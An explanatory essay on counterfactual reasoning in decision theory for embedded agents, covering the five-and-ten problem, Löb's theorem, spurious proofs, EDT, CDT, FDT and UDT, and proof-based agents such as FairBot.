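# Are an agent's counterfactuals facts to discover or features of its model?

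## What is an agent asking when it asks "what if I did otherwise"?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. According to most versions, the agent should work out what would happen under each action, then take the one with the best result. Because it evaluates every action but takes only one, it has to think about many things that never happen. In philosophy, a counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if things were different. An action counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given action, whether or not it will take it.

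This causes little trouble when the agent is outside the thing it is choosing about, like a player at a chessboard. It becomes a problem when the agent is part of the world it acts on, and the problem is worst when both are deterministic, because earlier states and fixed rules then leave only one action the agent will take. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein ask how anyone is then supposed to construct the situation "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which produced much of the writing on this question. The field is often called agent foundations, and its aim is to describe mathematically what reasoning and choosing consist of.

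### A program and two notes

A ten-line program is enough to raise the problem.

```
1   def universe():
2       note = agent()
3       return note
4   def agent():
5       value = {}
6       for note in [5, 10]:
7           value[note] = what_if(note)
8       if value[5] > value[10]:
9           return 5
10      return 10
```

Lines 1 to 3 are the world, which runs the agent and pays out whichever note the agent picks, $5 or $10. Lines 4 to 10 are the agent, which assigns a value to each note, takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher value, and otherwise takes the $10. Only money counts here.

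Line 7 calls a function, `what_if`, which the listing doesn't define. Suppose somebody writes it without any randomness. The program is then complete, and `agent()` returns the same note every time it runs. If that note is the $10, what should `what_if(5)` have returned during the run?

The answer is clearly 5, since line 3 pays whatever the agent takes. It is harder to say what makes 5 the right answer when the program never takes the $5. The difficulty is also practical, because an agent that can reason about its own code may fill in line 7 so badly that it takes the $5.

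### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the obstacles facing agents of this kind, uses two characters to explain the difference between outside and inside. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce. To choose well, he runs through the possible inputs and picks the best one. He is not part of the game, so he never has to think about himself.

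The standard formal model of a player like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI repeatedly sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. It assigns some probability to every environment a computer could run, and it chooses actions with high expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic because they treat the agent and the world as two kinds of stuff.

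Emmy acts in the real world, without a controller. Her brain is in the same room as the two notes, and which note she takes is also a fact about the room. She is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on. Embedded agents lack clean input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and alter themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

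Alexei's world would be written `universe(note)`, and he could pass in a 5 or a 10 and compare the results. The listing defines the program's world as `universe()`. Running it shows that it pays $10, but it takes no argument, so there is no alternative input to try.

Because Emmy is smaller than her world, she cannot consult the world itself when she wonders about the $5. She has to consult her world model, the representation of the world inside her. Such a model is usually compared to a map, which can show a fork where the actual road has none. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes in general terms how an agent uses its world model M. For each action *a*, the agent modifies M to represent what the world would look like if it took *a*, and calculates the expected utility of the result. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is a fair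 description of lines 6 to 10, but it leaves open how to modify M.

An agent choosing between the two notes cannot observe that its payoff is a function of its choice, because it only ever sees one choice and one payoff. From outside, the modifying may seem trivial, as if `what_if` could just return whatever number it receives. In the version of the survey that MIRI published, Demski and Garrabrant agree that this looks easy from outside. But the person outside wrote the problem down first and plugged an agent in afterwards, so they had already done most of the work by dividing the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole.

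### Three readings of "if I take the $5"

Suppose again that the program takes the $10. The sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5" could then mean at least three things, and line 7 would have to do something very different for each.

The simplest reading is the material conditional of elementary logic, on which "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q" and so is true whenever P is false. The program does not take the $5, so the sentence is true, but so are "if the program takes the $5, it gets nothing" and "if the program takes the $5, it gets a million dollars". A `what_if` that relied on this reading could return any number for an action the program does not take.

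No truth table can fix this. The program took $10 and got $10, so "If the program had taken the $5, it would have got $5" and "If the program had taken the $5, it would have got nothing" each join two false sentences. Any connective that depends only on the truth or falsity of the parts must treat the two conditionals alike, yet the first seems plainly right and the second plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes the same point with Janis Joplin, the singer who mocked consumerism in song. If she were alive today, she would metabolize food, but she would not drive a Mercedes-Benz.

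A statistician would more likely hear a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. By definition

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(takes $5 and gets $5) / P(takes $5).

An agent that is still unsure what it will do can compute the probability of an outcome given that it takes the $5. Once it has worked out from its own code that it will take the $10, it gives "takes $5" a probability of zero, and the conditional probability becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant, and also Soares and Fallenstein, raise this as a basic obstacle for embedded agents.

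If the agent is slightly unsure which action it will take, the conditional probability is defined again, but it may describe the wrong situation. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. If it takes the best action, then, it has been damaged, and it would pay a lot to have itself reset. The best action can therefore look worse than the poor one because of what would have led to it, not because of its results. Yudkowsky and Soares give a milder example, a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person picked up the $1, we should suspect that she had a reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer.

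That last sentence is a counterfactual, and philosophers have a stock pair of examples for telling counterfactuals apart from the ordinary, indicative "if":

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated has to accept the indicative sentence, in which we hold his death fixed and revise our opinion about who caused it. In the counterfactual, we stop assuming his death, change what Oswald did, and consider what would have followed. It is false unless another gunman was ready to step in. The same distinction applies to the two notes. "If the program took the $5, the machine must be faulty" is a reasonable remark from someone who opens the tray and finds a five, but line 7 needs a counterfactual.

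The word "counterfactual" is a little misleading here, since the "if" clause of such a conditional can be true. This suits a deliberating agent, which may not yet know which option it will take.

### Intervention

The best-known method for evaluating counterfactuals comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node has a rule that sets its value from the nodes pointing into it. An intervention sets one node to a chosen value, deletes the arrows coming into that node, and recomputes everything downstream.

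For the program, three nodes will do:

code → note → payout

The code determines the note, here $10, and the payout equals the note. To find out what would happen with the $5 note, we delete the arrow from the code to the note, set the note to $5, and recompute. The payout becomes $5, which is the desired answer. But the code node is unchanged, so the altered graph combines code that computes 10 with a $5 note, which happens in no actual run of the program.

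An example by the philosopher Eric Hiddleston, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why deleting the arrow matters. Lighting a cannon causes a flash and, at the same moment, a bang. Nobody lit the cannon, so there was neither. Most people accept that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. But under an intervention on the flash there would be no bang, because the intervention cuts the flash off from the lighting and the cannon stays unlit. This looks like a defect in an account of how people use "if", but it can be an advantage for an agent weighing its options, because the cut also removes the cosmic ray and the man buying $1 bills.

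Someone still has to draw the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine has no single node for "the agent's action", only a great many transistors. Drawing a boundary around some of them is a modeling choice, and a coarse boundary can leave out things that matter. Their example is an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. It is not clear that a graph without the transistors can represent that difference.

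### Four theories and two test cases

The main decision theories all evaluate an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability if the agent takes the action, then adding up the products. They disagree about what "if the agent takes the action" means.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probability, and so recommends the action that would be the best news.
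- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal effects, and holds fixed everything the action does not cause. One can state it with Pearl's interventions. An older version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, and uses the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that would obtain".
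- Functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends the output of one's decision algorithm that is best across everything that depends on that algorithm, such as other people's accurate predictions of it.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy that looks best before the agent takes any observation into account. A policy is a function from what the agent has observed to what it does.

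These theories do not have equal standing. Soares and Fallenstein reject CDT but describe it as the academic standard. FDT grew out of Dai's work. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many in the online rationality community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

When one agent chooses between two notes, all four theories should recommend taking the $10, provided they evaluate the "if" correctly. They disagree on two well-known problems. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence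 that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are settled and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. FDT and UDT also recommend taking only the opaque box.

The other problem is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two deterministic agents who know they are identical must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the following payoffs, with the agent's own listed first.

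| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

CDT recommends defecting, which earns one more point whatever the twin does. The other three recommend cooperating, on the grounds that the twins will match and so the only possible outcomes are 2 points each and 1 point each. In code, this is a universe that calls `agent()` twice. To work out what would happen if the agent defected, someone has to decide whether to overwrite one call or both, and running the program doesn't settle the choice.

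### Discovering the counterfactual or supplying it

Realism about counterfactuals is the view that there is a correct answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently, independent of anybody's model, and that the agent (or the theorist who designs it) must discover it. For a fixed program, this requires correct answers about logical counterfactuals, which are conditionals whose "if" clause is logically impossible. If the code returns 10, for example, "the code returns 5" is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another presentation of FDT, acknowledges that a full specification of the theory needs such conditionals.

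Soares and Fallenstein give a reason to think that some counterfactuals are better than others. We can imagine how the Internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. That reasoning would seem to remain good even after somebody proved that P and NP differ. Formally, though, anything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer the sensible consequence over a silly one. Soares and Fallenstein think decision theory needs a method for evaluating such conditionals, but they concede that a satisfactory general method may not exist.

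The rival view, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is a fact about what the program did but none about what would have happened had it done otherwise, so the agent's model has to supply an answer. Such doubts predate the literature on embedded agents. W. V. Quine asked whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two composers had been compatriots, and he suggested that no state of the world could settle it. David Lewis drew a milder lesson from such cases, that a counterfactual's meaning depends partly on the context in which it is used.

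*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for agents that model themselves as part of their world, in which the theorist must openly choose what to assume when an agent considers acting otherwise. Classical game theory assumes that when one player changes its behaviour, everyone else's policy stays the same. The framework does not make this assumption by default, and an agent in it that considers an action it would never take concludes that it must be in a different universe. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium, which it is not under the classical assumption.

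Yudkowsky and Soares are hard to classify as realists or nonrealists. They compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper and deny that these need be possible worlds that exist apart from any mind, which sounds nonrealist, but they argue for one particular way of writing the notes. Perhaps any nonrealist has to do something similar. In the MIRI text, Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, but they do not think that calling counterfactuals the agent's own invention clears up the confusion, because people do something when they decide, and it reliably gets them the $10. If `what_if(10)` returns 0 and `what_if(5)` returns 5, the program takes the $5 and leaves the $10, and nothing that happens ever contradicts the 0.

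## How can a program that wants money take $5 over $10?

`what_if(10)` can return 0 even when the programmer was careful, because a program can reach that answer by valid reasoning from a correct description of itself and its world. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money proves that the $5 is the better note.

### An agent that searches for proofs

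One way to fill in `what_if` is to have the agent prove theorems about what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency*, use an agent A and a universe U that look roughly like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
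        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The arrow is the material conditional, so "P → Q" is true whenever P is false. Each program can refer to the other's code and to its own, using a programming trick called quining. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about what a program returns. We assume the system is sound, meaning it proves only true sentences.

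If the search runs long enough, the agent returns 5. It seems that it should instead be able to prove that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 10, fail to prove anything that favors the $5, and so fall through to the last line and take the $10.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols:

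□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is odd, because □P → P means only that if the system proves P, then P is true, and a sound system seems like it should be able to prove that for every sentence.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves □P → P but not P. Then we can add "not P" as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system still proves □P → P, so it can use "not P" to prove that the original system has no proof of P. But that amounts to proving that adding "not P" creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

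*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of what this can do to an agent. The agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that the agent will kill itself would therefore lead it to do so. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so the agent finds it and kills itself.

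MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, describes this as the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument that the agent takes the $5 is as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
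2. The agent's search then reaches a proof of P, unless it has already stopped at some other proof with x > y. Either way, the agent returns 5.
3. When the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. So the first half of P is true.
4. When the agent returns 5, it does not return 10. So "A = 10" is false, and "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true, on the supposition that P is provable. That is, □P → P.
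6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the two listings and elementary logic, so the formal system can reproduce them: □(□P → P).
7. By Löb's theorem, □P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P, or of another sentence with x > y, and returns 5.

Every sentence the agent has proved is true, including "if I take the $10, I get $0", which is true because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this conditional a spurious proof. More generally, they use "spurious counterfactuals" for conditionals about an untaken action that mislead the agent and are true only because it does not take that action.

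The agent can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" by reading the code of the universe. This doesn't contradict "if A = 10 then U = 0", because together the two sentences imply only that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. So further reasoning would not help, since the agent would only prove more true sentences.

### How the problem came to light

The five-and-ten problem grew out of a proposal that worked on Newcomb's problem. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, with access to the source code of both. The agent searches for all proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent returns this action, the world returns this payoff", then returns the action with the highest payoff it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove without looking at its own code that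 taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

Slepnev's agent is protected against spurious proofs. Suppose it could prove that it will not take some action. It could then prove that this action pays a trillion dollars, since anything follows from a false premise. That would be the highest payoff it found, so it would take the action, and the formal system would have proved something false. The agent therefore cannot prove that it will not take an action, as long as the system is sound and the length limit allows these proofs.

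But in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev was dissatisfied with the limit itself, an arbitrary constant that the universe does not determine. Without a limit, the agent has to stop at some proof, and it may find a silly one before the serious one. Acting on the silly proof can make its conclusion true.

Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger of spurious proofs, published a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and if the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The separate program is malicious and looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. Such a proof exists, by the same use of Löb's theorem. The agent checks it, finds no error,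 and takes action 1 for 5.

The name was in print by the end of 2013, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), which reports results from a MIRI workshop and credits earlier work by Slepnev, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others.

### Is the agent rigged?

In the listing, a proof that favors the $5 ends the search, but a proof that favors the $10 does nothing. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. An agent that treated both notes the same way would stop at the first proof that ranked them, whichever one it favored, so its choice would depend on the order of the search. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the legitimate proof for it is very short.

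But Slepnev asks what happens if the universe performs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. The honest proof has to follow the computation to its end, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never takes that branch and can ignore what happens there. An agent that starts with short proofs, or with the actions likely to have them, may then find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in a payout of 0 instead, the agent may correctly avoid that branch because of a spurious proof.

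Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identified the steps at which search order matters. His agent proves one payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. The argument against it applies Löb's theorem to the sentence "A = 5". The agent can prove "if A = 5 then U = 5". Suppose "A = 5" is also provable. Then so is "A ≠ 10" and, vacuously, "if A = 10 then U = 0". If the agent finds these two conditionals, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So a proof of "A = 5" would make "A = 5" true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

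Two of the nine lines go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof", once for the $5 and once for the $10. For the $10, the agent needs to know that its search would find a proof of the payoff 0 before a proof of any other payoff. Otherwise, it cannot rule out that it would already have settled on 10. The two steps cannot always be available, because the agent could then prove by the same route that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

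To study the effect of order exactly, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a sentence is provable. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. His main theorem determines the choice from just the true payoffs and the first entry on each list. For the two notes, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs and ties going to the $10, it gives these results:

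| | Tests 0 first for the $10 | Tests 5 first for the $10 | Tests 10 first for the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 0 first for the $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| Tests 5 first for the $5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| Tests 10 first for the $5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

The agent goes wrong in two of the nine cases. In the top left case it takes the $10 but also records a payoff of 0 for the $5, a spurious counterfactual that does no damage there. Benson-Tilsen also proves that the agent is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. Slepnev's first agent did much the same by keeping the highest payoff it found. The chicken rule, Vladimir Nesov's instruction to take any action that the agent proves it will not take, also does much the same.

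### Doubts about the argument

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges line 2 of the derivation because "P is provable" does not mean that the agent will find a proof of P before it finds something else to act on. A proof that favors the $10 might come first and end the search, and the agent cannot rule this out without proving more about its own system than it can. The objection is right for an even-handed agent, and it matches what Benson-Tilsen found. It does not apply to the agent in the listing, which keeps searching after it finds a proof that favors the $10.

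The post explains at least an extreme version of this kind of lopsided agent. If someone has hard-coded an agent to search for a proof of one particular sentence and take the $5 if it finds one, it is not surprising that the agent takes the $5.

I think Fallenstein's note contains the best reply, though it predates the objection. A realistic agent can rarely prove that an action is the best one, so a more practical design has a fallback option and departs from it only if it can prove that another action does better. Fallenstein calls this a meliorizer, and the agent in the listing is one, with the $10 as its fallback. So a sensible designer might well choose the lopsidedness, even though it leaves the agent open to the five-and-ten problem.

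A satisficer, by contrast, takes an action once it has proved that the action yields at least a fixed amount. If that amount is $7, it won't take the $5. To do so, it would first have to prove that taking the $5 yields at least $7, and taking it would then make that theorem false, which can't happen if its proof system is sound. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, because it then has to work out what an untaken action would have paid, which the satisficer never does.

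One reply to the post grants that the breakdown is not inevitable and treats the problem as a test for decision algorithms. If the agent does take the $5, what reasoning could have led it to do so, and what does an agent that takes the $10 assume about that reasoning?

Line 2 also depends on how long the agent searches. □P means that a proof of some length exists, but the agent gives up after a while. A proof too long for the agent to reach has no effect on what it does, and if it gives up early enough, it takes the $10 by default. To repair the derivation, we have to replace "provable" with "provable in at most k symbols", where k is the agent's limit, and then the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies.

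Commenters on *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* disagree about whether Löb's theorem applies to a similar agent. For agents with a limited proof search, they cite a paper by Andrew Critch that proves a version of the theorem for such searches. Roughly, if a system can prove for all large k that a proof of the sentence about k within k symbols would make that sentence true, then it can prove the sentence for all large enough k. The proof for a particular k is the general proof plus the number k, which takes few symbols to write, so it fits within the limit. The derivation therefore still works for agents that can search through long enough proofs.

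### The same trouble without proofs

An agent that uses probabilities can go wrong in the same way. If it follows EDT and is certain that it will take the $5, it has to divide 0 by 0 to value the $10. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own source code is always certain of its action, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a fixed program returns is a logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant add that less perfect reasoners can have this problem too, since they may work out what they are going to do.

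A programmer could tell the agent what to use in place of 0/0, but the probability axioms give no guidance. They require that, for each possible payoff u,

P(U = u and A = 10) = P(U = u | A = 10) × P(A = 10).

When P(A = 10) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the conditional probability is. An agent therefore breaks no rule by assuming that taking the $10 would pay nothing. It then takes the $5, which justifies its certainty that it would. Benson-Tilsen describes the problem in this setting as conditioning on statements of probability zero.

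The probability of the material conditional is always defined, but using it is no better. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent relies on a function that gives 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both sentences are true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. The function would score well if graded by how little probability it gave to false sentences, although relying on it cost the agent 995.

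### A cosmic ray

A real agent may never be certain of its own action, because it cannot know that its hardware will run its code correctly. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the answer can still be bad, as it was for the agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays struck its circuits.

Soares gives a numerical version in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a 2017 MIRI exchange. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do. It would then need to visit the emergency room, which costs $1,000. The agent also knows that it takes the $100 if and only if the ray hits it.

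Call the probability of a hit ε. Then

P(hit | takes $100) = P(hit and takes $100) / P(takes $100) = ε/ε = 1.

So the expected value given that the agent takes the $100 is $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The expected value given that it takes the $1 is $1, so EDT recommends the $1. Because ε cancels, the result is the same whether the chance of a hit is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The agent's belief about itself is also accurate, since an agent that reasons this way takes the $100 only when the ray hits it.

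Soares accepts that EDT's answer is consistent with the problem as he states it, but he objects that the agent has gone along with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A CDT agent does not treat its choice as evidence about the ray, so it takes the $100, which makes it false that it takes the $100 only when hit. Nobody can truthfully describe a CDT or FDT agent as being in this situation. Soares counts this as a merit, because he thinks the purpose of running a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible.

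Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble when it reasons about that case.

Some kinds of uncertainty do work. Suppose that with a small probability p, a harmless coin flip picks the note in the agent's place. The agent then has at least a p/2 chance of taking the $10, and its payoff is $10 whenever it does, so P(U = 10 | A = 10) = 1, whatever the agent was planning to do. The cosmic ray differs because an agent that takes the $10 after being hit also has a hospital bill.

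A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested something similar as an aid to proofs: assume each agent has a small probability p of acting at random, and let p shrink to zero. Another participant objected that this works as intended only if all copies of the agent randomize together, which is unrealistic for two separate prisoners. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the predictor runs a copy of an agent that expects to take both boxes, and the two randomize independently. If a coin flip makes the agent take only the opaque box, the copy has almost certainly still taken both, and the chance that the million is there is only p/2. The agent concludes that taking one box earns almost nothing, and it keeps taking both.

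## Can the correct logical counterfactual be found?

An agent that takes the $5 because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get $0" has treated a material conditional as a counterfactual. A realist about counterfactuals would say that there was a correct counterfactual, "if I took the $10, I would get $10", and that the agent lacked a method for finding it. Soares and Fallenstein looked for such a method, as did a loose group of researchers and programmers around MIRI.

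### The case for impossible conditionals

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and returns the agent's best action. The procedure would serve as a definition, so nobody would have to run it. They thought that people who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to design practical shortcuts for finding it. The procedure has to evaluate every action, but if the agent is a fixed program, all but one of those actions are logically impossible.

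CDT relies on impossible scenarios too, though it seems to avoid them by asking only what a change in the agent's physical action would cause. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it holds the twin's choice fixed while varying the agent's, so it considers outcomes in which the twins act differently. Those outcomes cannot occur, because the twins run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein think these are the wrong impossible scenarios to use, and that we should vary the output of the algorithm, which determines what both machines do, instead of the output of one machine.

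Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an intelligent agent with a bad method for evaluating counterfactuals will not by default replace it with a good one. Suppose somebody is about to copy a CDT agent and set it against the copy. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it turns itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and both will then get 2 points instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it declines, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same both times, but its counterfactuals have changed. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that "the best action" depends on a method for evaluating counterfactuals as well as on preferences.

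### A node for the algorithm

One of their two attempts adapts Pearl's graphs. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the graph gets an extra node for the algorithm that both twins run, with every arrow pointing down:

```
              A()
             /   \
   agent's action  twin's action
             \   /
            payoff
```

To evaluate defection, we set the top node to "defect" and recompute. Both twins defect and the agent gets 1. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives the agent 2, so cooperating is better.

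This works because a person drew the graph. An accurate description of the world would be about molecules. To draw the graph from it, a procedure would have to distinguish the algorithm from the physical processes that carry it out, and then recognize that two machines run the same algorithm. It is unclear how the procedure would do so if the twin's code were in another programming language, or if someone had deliberately obscured it.

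Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough to build the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 points and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. To get that answer, the graph must have arrows to the opponent's action from both A() and a source of randomness, even though the opponent is not a copy of the agent.

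It is also unclear how a change to one logical fact should affect others. In Pearl's graphs, each node has a rule that computes its value from its causes, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for mathematical facts. Suppose an agent cooperates if a certain large number is prime, and the number is prime. An unrelated program tests the same number and prints "prime". If the agent had defected, would the number have been composite, and would the program have printed something different? It seems absurd to say that arithmetic would have been different. But if we keep arithmetic fixed, we need some other reason to change the output of a program that resembles the agent's without being a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and they don't have an answer.

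### Letting the proofs find the copies

Their other attempt, proof-based UDT, doesn't use the graph. The environment is already a program that contains the agent's code, so we can assume that the agent returns a certain action and try to prove what the environment returns. Proving this requires tracing the assumption to every place where the agent's output matters, so nobody has to find those places in advance.

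```
def UDT(E, A):
    for outcome in outcomes, best first:
        for action in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = action → E() = outcome":
                return action
    return the first action in the list
```

E is the environment's program, A is the agent's, and the arrow is still the material conditional. No ordinary computer can run the fourth line, which requires a provability oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the listing to define the best action, not to be a practical algorithm.

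Now let the agent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma be this very procedure, applied to itself. The outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

1. Does PA prove that cooperating yields 3? No, because the twin would cooperate too, and the payoff would be 2.
2. Does PA prove that defecting yields 3? No, because the twin would defect too, and the payoff would be 1.
3. Does PA prove that cooperating yields 2? Yes, by reading the environment's code. The agent cooperates.

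The agent is protected from spurious proofs at lines 1 and 2 in the same way as Slepnev's first agent. If PA proved that cooperating yields 3, the agent would cooperate and get 2, so PA would have proved something false. The same goes for defecting. The agent is safe because it first looks for a proof of the best outcome and acts on any proof it finds.

Proof search also works for some scrambled versions of the universe. A reply in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* points out that the agent still does well if its formal system can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original.

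The most impressive result of this kind comes from LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), who study programs that can read each other's source code before they play. An older design, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots with trivially different code defect against each other. FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Take two FairBots with different code. If PA proves that either one cooperates, the other cooperates. PA can therefore prove that if it proves both cooperate, then both do, and by Löb's theorem it follows that PA proves both cooperate. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, within limits. If those systems are sound, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that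 cooperates.

But FairBot doesn't compare its own options. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Proof-based UDT can weigh its options only when it can prove what they lead to. That excludes most environments involving chance and some in which other agents are searching for proofs about what the UDT agent will do. It can also lose to a less capable player. In a game that Slepnev described, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the UDT agent is a powerful predictor and will adapt, and so writes 9. The agent simulates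 the human, finds that its best response is 1, and writes that. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can hurt an agent in this way.

### The program that always returns Low

The definition was supposed to cover any agent, so we can try it on a very simple one. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low. The possible actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. What is the best action available to this program?

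The answer should be High, but suppose Med comes before High in the list of actions. The procedure checks whether PA proves "A() = Med → E() = 3". PA proves it, because the code plainly never returns Med, and anything follows from a false premise. The procedure then reports that Med is best. If High comes first, the procedure reports High, but a spurious proof would have supported Med equally well.

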